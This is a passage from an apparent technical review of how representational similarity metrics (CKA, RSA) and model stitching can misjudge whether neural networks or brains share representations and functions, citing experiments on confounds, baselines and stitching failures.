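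Input structure can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four units that respond to directions on a circle, each with its own preferred direction. Rotating all four preferences together loses no information, since a rotated readout recovers the input equally well, but it changes the inner products between responses. For inputs at the four compass points, CKA between a network with preferences at those points and one rotated by 45 degrees is 0.82. The rotated network's centered Gram matrix is proportional to that of the inputs, so Cui and colleagues' correction removes all of it, leaving nothing to compare. In trained networks that reconstructed rotated images of a handwritten character, CKA fell steadily as the difference in rotation grew, while the rotation had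 no clear relation to reconstruction error. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth conclude that the correction cannot, in general, remove this effect.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

A simpler check is to repeat the comparison with untrained networks of the same architectures, using the same inputs, metric and layer search. This captures the combined effects of architecture and input structure, including the nonlinear ones that regression misses.

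Some convergence results far exceed what untrained networks produce. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) found alignment 30 to 100 times higher between trained models than between randomly initialized ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues broke down the similarity tables of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. After calibration by shuffling, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks scored near the bottom of that range. Untrained networks shared structure with one another, but it differed strongly from the structure trained models shared. Pixel similarity therefore doesn't explain the common dimensions, most of which human raters described as object concepts or as a mixture of concepts and appearance.

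*Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) used image networks to predict how similar people find the marks in charts. On most tasks, networks with random weights predicted this about as well as the average squared difference between pixels did, which illustrates that untrained networks mostly pass on similarity already present in the inputs. For color, random weights did only slightly worse than trained ones, so without this baseline, a researcher studying color perception could easily have attributed the result to training.

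The baseline from an untrained network depends on choices such as image size and normalization. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) reexamined a finding that an untrained network matched the early visual area V1 better than a trained one did. The advantage appeared when the images were 224 pixels wide but not at 32 pixels, the size used in training, and the paper traces it to a normalization convention. Without the right normalization, the dissimilarity tables mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the network overall, especially in the untrained network.

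A pair of trained networks that scores below the untrained baseline may still have learned something in common. Training can make both networks' representations depend less on the pixels and more on the same categories, while adding enough differences between the networks to lower their score. In Cui and colleagues' first example, the related trained networks scored 0.95 and the random ones 0.99. The two scores have different sources, so subtracting one from the other does not measure learned similarity.

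### Different features with the same dissimilarity table

Trained networks can also appear similar because the features they use vary together in the inputs, as cows and grass do in the disjunction problem. If rounder objects in the inputs also tend to be smoother, a system that registers only roundness can appear similar to one that registers only surface smoothness.

| Object | Roundness | Smoothness |
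|---|---|---|
| marble | 10 | 10 |
| apple | 9 | 8 |
| pinecone | 4 | 3 |
| brick | 0 | 0 |

In the first system, marble and apple differ by 1, pinecone and brick by 4, apple and pinecone by 5, marble and pinecone by 6, apple and brick by 9, and marble and brick by 10. In the second, the same pairs differ by 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Although neither system uses the other's feature, both put the pairs in the same order, so RSA with a rank correlation gives a perfect 1. CKA is 0.98.

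If a ball of wool (round but rough) and a glass cube (smooth but angular) replace the apple and the pinecone, the first system treats the marble and the wool as identical, while the second treats the marble and the cube as identical. RSA falls from 1 to −0.5 and CKA from 0.98 to 0, although neither system has changed.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call such features second-order confounds. Each feature must predict an object's category, and the distances between categories must also be similar for both features. They use "mimic effect" for a high score between systems that use different features, and "modulation effect" for a score that changes with the choice of inputs.

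### Networks that read a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues showed that a very small confound is enough. They trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between its representations of the ten classes. They then searched for ten pixel positions, one per class, whose distances from one another matched those between the representations, and added a colored pixel to every image at the position for its class. A second classifier, trained on these images, learned to use only the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel present and close to chance without it.

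On test images that contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two classifiers was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the class distances, even though the second classifier still relied entirely on the pixel. On images without the pixel, the score was low in every case.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, using a 5-by-5-pixel patch. A network that used only the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural photographs. This comparison involved only eight categories, which give 28 distances, but the full table for 3,200 images gave qualitatively similar results.

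In both experiments, the researchers chose the positions to fit the similarity table they wanted to match. Few natural confounds would fit so well, so the last experiment is more relevant. It compared networks with the human inferior temporal cortex, and the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories. Animate categories were close together and far from inanimate ones, and faces were closer to other faces than to bodies. Networks that read these pixels matched the brain data as well as a normally trained network did, and better than networks with randomly placed pixels. Color, texture and shape could follow the same hierarchy in real photographs, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in all three.

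An untrained baseline would probably not expose the pixel networks, because they learned to rely on the pixel during training. Regressing out the inputs would not help much either, since one pixel hardly changes the overall similarity of two images. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes such unknown confounds. They also say that their simulations do not show that such confounds caused the published matches between networks and brains.

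The dissimilarity table depends on the chosen inputs, as the wool and the glass cube show. This weakens a possible reply based on holism, the philosophical view that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. According to that reply, two systems with the same table represent the world alike by definition, but this leaves unanswered which features each system uses. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) adds that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms as shared, and that the method gives no way to decide which of them matters for recognizing objects.

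### Spurious structure from the order of a task

The timing of the experiment is another source of false agreement in brain data. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which peaks about six seconds after neural activity. Signals from closely spaced events therefore overlap, and researchers use regression to estimate each condition's contribution. The errors in these estimates are correlated. For instance, if the expected signals of two conditions correlate at 0.5, pure white noise produces estimated activity patterns that correlate at −0.5.

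*Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows how severe this can be. Participants in a decision-making task moved through 16 states, some of which often followed others. RSA on a frontal brain area grouped the states neatly, in a way that seemed to reflect the structure of the task. The same analysis on white noise produced nearly the same grouping. The similarities from noise accounted for 84 percent of the variance in those from the real data.

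Two brain areas, or two people who perform the task in the same order, can therefore appear to share a representation when they share only the task schedule. Comparing patterns from separate scanning runs reduces the problem. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates the similarity table directly from the raw signal and includes the noise in its model. The method greatly reduces the bias but does not eliminate it when the signal is very weak. The problem does not arise when researchers record an artificial network's activations directly, so it affects only convergence claims that extend to brains.

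### Statistical inference for RSA

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), who develop RSA, accept part of this criticism in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. They note that correlations between dissimilarity tables are usually positive even for very different representations, because physically similar inputs tend to be similar in all of them. A score above zero therefore shows that two systems share some information about the inputs, but is weak evidence for any particular model of the brain. They recommend comparing each model with rival models and with the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to reach given noise and differences between subjects.

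Such comparisons need error bars that account for the choice of both subjects and inputs. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling subjects and inputs together counts measurement noise three times. Suppose subjects contribute a variance of 1, inputs 2 and noise 3. The true total is 6, but the simple bootstrap gives 1 + 2 + 3 · 3 = 12. Resampling only subjects gives 1 + 3 = 4, and resampling only inputs gives 2 + 3 = 5. Their correction combines the three estimates:

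corrected variance = 2 · (subjects only + inputs only) − both together

Here that is 2 · (4 + 5) − 12 = 6. For models with adjustable weights, they also fit the weights on some subjects and inputs and test them on others, so that a more flexible model has no unfair advantage. The conclusions generalized as intended in simulations where they knew the correct model and in tests on recordings from mice and humans.

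Bootstrapping over inputs estimates how much a similarity score would vary across other inputs from the same population. If nearly all round objects in a collection of photographs are smooth, nearly all will be smooth in the resampled sets too. The bootstrap can then give a narrow error bar around a score that depends entirely on the correlation between roundness and smoothness. Comparing rival models helps only if at least one of them uses the other feature and the inputs distinguish between the models.

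### Choosing inputs that separate the features

The most direct remedy is to vary the suspected features independently, so that every shape occurs with every texture, as in the example with the wool and the glass cube. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend testing on a wider range of datasets and using "controversial stimuli", images chosen because two models make different predictions about them. A later version of the work, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), calls for more RSA studies that manipulate images to test a specific theory.

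Such tests have so far given mixed results. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment to test which visual features allow networks to predict the macaque recordings. They concluded that good predictions are a poor measure of whether a network and the inferior temporal cortex work alike. Mahner and colleagues repeated their own analysis on photographs of objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. The models with the most widely shared dimensions were largely the same as before (rank correlation 0.81). That makes it less likely that the original photographs alone produced the result, though changing the background and the angle does not separate an object's shape from its texture.

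Even independent features don't count equally in a similarity score. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by two independent features, one easy to compute and one hard. Both had the same role in the final classification, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the layer before the output. RSA and CKA on that layer would mostly measure agreement about the easy feature. To test whether two networks share the hard feature, a researcher can compare them on inputs that all have the same value of the easy one, so that only other features contribute to the differences between inputs.

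## High scores for networks that behave differently

Similarity scores are not a reliable measure of what networks have learned, because they can fail to match how networks behave. Researchers have found high scores between networks with very different abilities, and have changed a network's scores almost at will while its accuracy stayed nearly the same.

### Three networks with similar early layers

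Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer image classifier: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one trained on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorize, and one left untrained. In the early layers, CKA was high between the network trained on the correct labels and each of the other two, whether or not the networks started from the same random seed.

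The networks' filters, the small patterns of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image, looked completely different. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because layers with different filters can produce the same Gram matrix. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's output, are a better test. Davari and colleagues trained probes on the first two layers to predict the true labels, and the probes' accuracy on new images differed between the three networks despite the high CKA.

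The high scores were computed with the unbiased estimator, so small batches don't explain them. The more likely cause is structure in the inputs, which both trained and untrained early layers largely preserve.

### Changing the scores of a working network

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues manipulated a network's CKA map, the table of CKA scores between every pair of its layers. They started with a trained network that classified 85.9 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then trained it further to reproduce its original outputs while bringing its map M close to a target map T:

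loss = difference from the original outputs + λ · Σ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

The second term is zero when the maps match and grows as they become more different. The program adjusted the weight λ during training. If validation accuracy fell too far below the original, it multiplied λ by 0.8 to preserve the outputs. Otherwise, it divided λ by 0.8 to put more emphasis on matching the maps.

| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, CKA with an RBF kernel |
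|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also altered networks to produce maps that looked like things such as a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and these networks had accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the original network averaged 66.0 percent accuracy, and the three networks altered with linear CKA averaged between 65.5 and 66.0. In wide versions of the image classifier ResNet-34, the procedure removed the block structure and gave the networks nearly the same map as a thin one, while accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The procedure worked less well for making all the layers of a vision transformer dissimilar, which lowered its accuracy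 from 88.7 to 85.2 percent.

In the network with maximally similar layers, the optimizer had moved a group of images, all from one class, far from the rest. This is the outlier effect again, but it arose from training rather than from moving inputs by hand.

The experiment has limits as evidence about convergence. The maps compare layers of one network, not separate networks, and networks with equal accuracy can still give different answers on some images. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for having a particular CKA map. Davari and colleagues' caution that such changes may not occur in many applications is also relevant here. They say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general and are more concerned about cases where researchers don't know or control how a network was produced, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

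### Predicting differences in accuracy

Ding and colleagues also computed their rank correlations between distance and accuracy for networks without this manipulation. They used the most accurate representation in each set as the reference. A metric scores 1 if representations farther from the reference always differ more from it in accuracy.

The correlations were high when the representations came from different layers of BERT. They were often much lower when only the random seeds differed.

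| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | probe for matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Image classifiers: seed and layer | probe for 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image classifiers: seed and layer | probe for house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
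| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image classifiers: seed | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

(PWCCA has no values for the image classifiers because their layers had more units than there were inputs.)

Distances computed only on ordinary sentences partly predicted which networks would fail when word overlap was misleading, an encouraging result for the metrics. Ding and colleagues measured these distances between 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model. Other researchers had fine-tuned the copies with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. But on pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where the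 words match but the second sentence doesn't follow, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent.

The last three rows are more relevant to convergence claims because they compare networks whose seeds differ from the start of training. The correlations in these rows were weak, and for numerical reasoning they were indistinguishable from chance at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among these networks, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for at the same time.

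Differences in accuracy are also a crude measure of behavior. Two networks that are each right 80 percent of the time can disagree on up to 40 percent of inputs if they make mistakes on different ones. A metric that places them far apart is then correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 metrics, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data about linked items). Two of its six tests compare scores with behavior, one using accuracy and the other using individual predictions. Three more check whether networks trained in the same way get higher scores with each other than networks deliberately trained in different ways. The last checks whether nearby layers score higher than distant ones.

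The table gives results for two of the networks, BERT on movie reviews (the first number in each cell) and the image classifier ResNet-18 on photographs (the second). Neighbor overlap is closely related to mutual kNN. It divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors in the two lists.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes, sizes equalized | Neighbor overlap | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
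| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Groups with different shares of random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Groups that rely to different degrees on a planted clue to the label | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
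| Groups with different amounts of altered training data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. PWCCA's negative values on BERT mean that networks with higher PWCCA similarity scores tended to behave less alike. In the three group tests, 1 means that every pair from the same group scored higher than every pair from different groups. A random ordering would score about 0.44 with two groups of five networks and 0.17 with five groups of five.

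No metric ranked first in all three domains. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbor overlap ranked first for images but twelfth for language. Procrustes was in the better half in all three domains but didn't rank first in any. Small choices in method also affected the results. On BERT, Procrustes separated the groups with random labels much better when the researchers didn't equalize the sizes first (0.86 instead of 0.49).

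CKA perfectly separated the ResNet-18 networks trained on different shares of random labels, although Davari and colleagues had found high CKA between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. The two results are compatible. ReSi compares the last hidden layer, where training has had more effect than in the first few layers. It also checks only the order of the scores, as the layer-matching test does, whereas a researcher with a single pair of networks and a score of 0.95 has no other scores to compare it with.

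Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what networks learn, so networks from one group may still differ internally. In the two behavior tests, the networks differed only in their seeds. They also note in their earlier survey that two networks may behave alike on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

### The same function with different hidden layers

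In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) explain mathematically why similarity scores may not reflect how similarly networks behave. They study linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

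The inputs are the same four as in the first example: cat (1, 1), dog (1, −1), car (−1, 1) and truck (−1, −1). The task is to output 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. One network copies only the first number into its hidden layer. The other also copies the second number (size), multiplied by 10, but W₂ gives it a weight of zero. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but CKA between their hidden layers is 0.01 because size accounts for almost all the variance in the second network's hidden layer.

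It is just as easy to construct networks that score high but behave differently. Suppose both networks copy both numbers unchanged into their hidden layers, but one outputs the first number and the other outputs the second. Every metric gives a perfect score because the hidden layers are identical, yet the networks differ on dog and car.

Braun and colleagues derive a formula for all the weights that solve a given task and show that the hidden representation can take almost any form. In one example, a network solves its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the inputs form the outline of an elephant. In another, they take a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and rearrange its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

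They then let the weights of such linear networks drift at random among solutions to the same task. RSA scores between the drifting networks fluctuated unpredictably, even though the networks' function never changed. They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. Its accuracy depended more on what kind of solution each network used than on whether the networks computed the same function.

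### Training conditions that link representation and function

Training could favor solutions with similar hidden layers, since it doesn't pick at random from all possible solutions. But Braun and colleagues found that two common requirements, low error on new data and robustness to input noise, don't constrain the hidden layer. Input noise raises the expected error by an amount proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the network's overall function.

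Noise in the weights does. It raises the expected error in proportion to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the inputs as columns, if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled. The first term is the total squared activity of the hidden layer, so activity that the task doesn't need now has a cost. In the example, a small random change to the weights in W₂ causes 101 times as much squared error in the network with the enlarged size unit. The solutions that minimize this error all have the same Gram matrix, which depends only on the training data and reflects the similarities between the target outputs.

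Minimizing the size of the weights, which weight decay encourages, also leads to a unique Gram matrix, but this matrix mixes similarities between the inputs with similarities between the targets. RSA therefore tracks function reliably only if both networks satisfy the same constraint. If one network has minimal weights and the other has minimal sensitivity to weight noise, their RSA score is imperfect even when they compute the same function.

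Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify another condition that links the two. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, updates the weights in small steps based on random batches of data. To a first approximation, this is equivalent to minimizing

average loss + η · average ‖gradient‖²

where η is the size of the steps. Ziyin and Chuang prove that when η is very small, any two deep linear networks that minimize this sum have perfectly aligned layers, with a CKA of exactly 1. The networks can differ in width and depth, and one can receive an invertible linear transformation of the other's inputs. Almost all other solutions with equally low loss lack this property. The proof concerns the minimum itself and doesn't show that training reaches it.

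This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for convergence among these results, but it holds only under strict conditions. Ziyin and Chuang show that the alignment breaks under weight decay, when the two networks' labels are transformed differently, or when only one network's data contain certain features. Training with infinitely small steps also breaks it, because traces of the initial weights remain in the final representation. Under the theorem, every layer also aligns with every other layer, even within one network, because the middle layers only rotate and rescale their input. Real networks with useful intermediate steps should not show this alignment across all layers.

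The two papers' results on weight decay seem to conflict because they cover different comparisons. With minimal weights, two networks trained on the same inputs end up with the same Gram matrix. If one of them receives transformed inputs, the matrices generally differ, because they still depend on the similarities between inputs. The second case is closer to comparing a vision model with a language model.

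### Outputs that are almost the same

If two classifiers give identical probabilities, their representations must match up to an invertible linear map, provided two conditions hold. Each network's probabilities must depend on inner products between its representation of the input and a weight vector for each label, as in most classifiers and language models, and the representations and weight vectors must span the whole space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly identical.

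Suppose one classifier places its representations of cats, dogs, cars and trucks at the four positions used above, and another swaps the positions of dogs and trucks. In both, each label's weight vector is five times the position of its class. Both networks give the correct label a probability above 99.99 percent for a picture of a cat. They differ only in that one gives more of the remaining probability to dog than to truck, and the other does the reverse. CKA between the two arrangements is 0.50, less than the average of 0.67 for randomly matched classes, and no linear map turns one into the other.

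Nielsen and colleagues prove that lengthening the weight vectors of two classifiers can bring their outputs arbitrarily close, by the usual measure of difference between probability distributions, without making their representations more similar. Two classifiers can therefore both be almost perfect on their training data and have very different representations. Some of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 had similar accuracy but very different representations. They also propose a distance between outputs, based on log-probabilities, that guarantees similar representations when it is small. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

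### What a near-perfect score guarantees

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity can imply functional similarity. They prove that if simple maps can convert each of two representations into the other without loss, then whatever a later layer can compute from one, it can also compute from the other with the help of such a map. They tested this with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks. For each pair, they measured how much of the variance in each layer a simple map could reconstruct from the other, and used model stitching to test whether one layer could replace the other. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability that the replacement kept at least 95 percent of the accuracy. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely followed one version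 of the reconstruction score.

The guarantee covers only what later layers could compute. The two networks with identical hidden layers meet its condition perfectly but still output different numbers. The guarantee also requires a score of 1, or very close to it. A reconstruction that recovers 99 percent of the variance can still miss a small component that the output depends on, and two networks can have a CKA of 0.99 while sharing only one direction out of 101.

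Almudévar and Ortega also often found that one layer could successfully replace another despite a low reconstruction score. Two layers can contain the same information about the task and differ in everything else. Almudévar and Ortega compared only supervised image networks of the same general type, so it is unclear how far this extends to language models.

A similarity score, whether high or low, therefore does not establish whether two networks share a function. Establishing that requires testing what the networks do with their representations.

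## Model stitching as a functional test

Model stitching tests whether the late layers of one network can use the representation that another network's early layers produce. The result is an accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a similarity score. But stitching can also make very different networks look alike.

### The procedure

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, A, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver, B.

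1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Choose where to cut each network, usually at the same depth.
3. Insert a connecting layer s, so that the output for an input x is B_late(s(A_early(x))).
4. Train only the connecting layer.
5. Measure the combination's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with B's own accuracy.

The comparison can be a difference, called the stitching penalty, or a ratio, called relative accuracy. If B alone classifies 90 percent of images correctly and the stitched network classifies 87 percent correctly, the penalty is 3 points and the relative accuracy is 0.97.

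The two linear networks that separate animals from vehicles can be stitched together in either direction without losing accuracy, even though CKA between their hidden layers was 0.01. One of them also stores size, enlarged tenfold, in a second hidden unit that its output doesn't use. When this network is the sender, the connecting layer copies the first unit and drops the size unit. When it is the receiver, the connecting layer copies the other network's only unit into the first unit and sets the size unit to zero.

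Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet. They took the first layers from three similar networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a set of scene photographs) and one on both. AlexNet alone misclassified 43 percent of ImageNet photographs. Without a trained connecting layer, the combinations misclassified more than 99 percent, as expected if units don't match up between networks. The table gives the error with a trained layer.

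| Cut after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and that the fifth is more specific to the task.

### Choices that decide the result

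If the connecting layer is too powerful, it can learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) showed an extreme case of this in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. When they retrained all the late layers instead of a single connecting layer, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

Most researchers therefore use a linear map plus a constant. They apply the same map at every position in the image in convolutional networks and to every token in transformers. Even this map can be large. It has 4,160 parameters between two 64-channel layers and about 263,000 between two 512-channel layers.

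As with the metrics, the form of the stitching map determines which differences between representations the test detects. A map that works on one position at a time cannot move information between positions. Shuffling the positions in a layer therefore hurts a stitched network's performance, as Bansal and colleagues point out, while CKA stays the same.

The training objective matters more. In task-trained stitching, the connecting layer learns whatever makes the final answers correct. In direct matching, it learns to reproduce the receiver's own activations and never sees the labels:

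task-trained: minimize the average loss of B_late(s(A_early(x))) against the correct label

direct: minimize the average of ‖s(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖

Direct matching is an ordinary regression, which researchers can judge by its remaining error or by the accuracy of the stitched network. The two measures can give very different results. In the example with the size unit, a regression from the smaller network reproduces only 1 percent of the larger network's variance, yet the stitched network makes no mistakes.

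*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared task-trained stitching with direct matching on pairs of image networks that differed only in their random seeds. Task-trained stitching was nearly perfect for most layers of ResNet-20, and its worst result, with the stitch after the first layer, still reached 80 percent of the receiving network's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well in many layers but failed completely in several others. Task training worked most reliably when it started from the directly matched solution, so a failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good solution.

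Two baselines help interpret the result. One uses an untrained sender, which shows what the connecting layer and the receiver can achieve without learned features in the sender. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using this comparison to measure unwanted learning by the connecting layer. The other, self-stitching, joins a network to itself at the same cut. Copying the activations unchanged would reproduce the original network, so any loss in performance means that the connecting layer was poorly trained, and any gain means that it does more than translate.

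In Bansal and colleagues' test, an untrained sender did poorly at later cuts but had only a small penalty at early ones. Successful stitching at the first layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing. The same caution applies to the first rows of Lenc and Vedaldi's table, since even untrained early layers preserve much of the image.

### Networks that stitch although CKA is low

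Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. On CIFAR-10, networks with the same design but different random seeds could replace each other's early layers at every cut, and error rose by at most about 3 points. When they stitched networks trained with labels to networks that had learned their features without labels, error on ImageNet rose by at most about 5 points.

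In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, but CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The contrast was greater for networks trained on different amounts of data. CKA between a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on 25,000 fell to 0 at some layers, but giving a network trained on fewer images the early layers of the 25,000-image network made it more accurate.

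Csiszárik and colleagues independently found in the same year that stitched networks with high accuracy could also differ in CKA. This is probably because CKA counts all the variance in a layer, while a stitched network needs only the part that the receiver uses. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and a copy of it has 1,000 additional units of random noise with the same variance. With enough inputs, CKA between the two is 0.30, but the connecting layer can ignore the noise.

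*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* derives an upper bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Such a bound can guarantee low error when alignment is high, but stitching may still work when alignment is low.

These results are good evidence that a low CKA score can exaggerate the differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues went further and concluded that separately trained networks have essentially equivalent representations. That conclusion follows only if stitching fails when representations differ, and later experiments tested whether it does.

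### Layers that should not match

Earlier studies had mostly stitched layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network to every block of the others. They expected each layer to match one or two layers at about the same depth.

Stitching almost always worked when the sender's layer was proportionally deeper in its network than the receiver's layer was in its own. The output of a late layer could even replace that of a very early one. Most combinations with an untrained network failed, so the connecting layer wasn't powerful enough to learn the task alone.

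Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might retain more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or at least all the information about its class. Alternatively, the connecting layer might be "hacking" the receiver by giving it activations that are unlike its normal ones but still lead to the right answer. To check, they measured how far the activations from task-trained stitching were from the receiver's normal ones. The distance was usually larger than with direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

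In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much stronger evidence of hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. They ran it both between networks and within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the share of layers each method matched correctly, with ResNet-18 first and the transformers second in each cell.

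| Method | Within one network | Between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitching | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |
| Guessing | 13% / 8% | 13% / 8% |

Task-trained stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Near-ties probably explain part of this. When almost every combination reaches the receiver's full accuracy, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. Even so, a test that gives almost every layer a top score can't identify which layers correspond.

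Balogh and Jelasity then trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector could almost perfectly separate activations produced by task-trained stitching from the receiver's normal ones. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and training started from an exact copy. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations it produced looked normal. Direct matching also tracked differences in probe accuracy well, often better than CKA.

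A stitched network can therefore get the right answers through computations that the receiver never performs on its own. Balogh and Jelasity say that task-trained stitching can still show that two layers are not functionally similar if they fail even this lenient test. That holds only if training didn't get stuck, which self-stitching with the same settings can help to check.

### Stitching different cues, different tasks and noise

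In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested stitching on networks they knew relied on different information. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits on backgrounds whose color varied at random, and another to recognize the color of plain patches without digits.

The connecting layer was first trained on images in which each digit always had the same background color. When the color network sent its representations to the digit network, accuracy was 99.9 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible. One could object that the color network may have passed on some shape information, since untrained or unused features can preserve it.

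To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connecting layer on plain color patches with no digits in them. The receiver had learned only from gray digits, which it recognized 99 percent of the time. The stitched network still classified the patches with 100 percent accuracy at every cut.

Next, they replaced the sender with artificial activations. For each of the ten classes, they generated a random list of activations and made thousands of slightly noisy copies of it. A connecting layer trained on these copies matched the digit network's accuracy.

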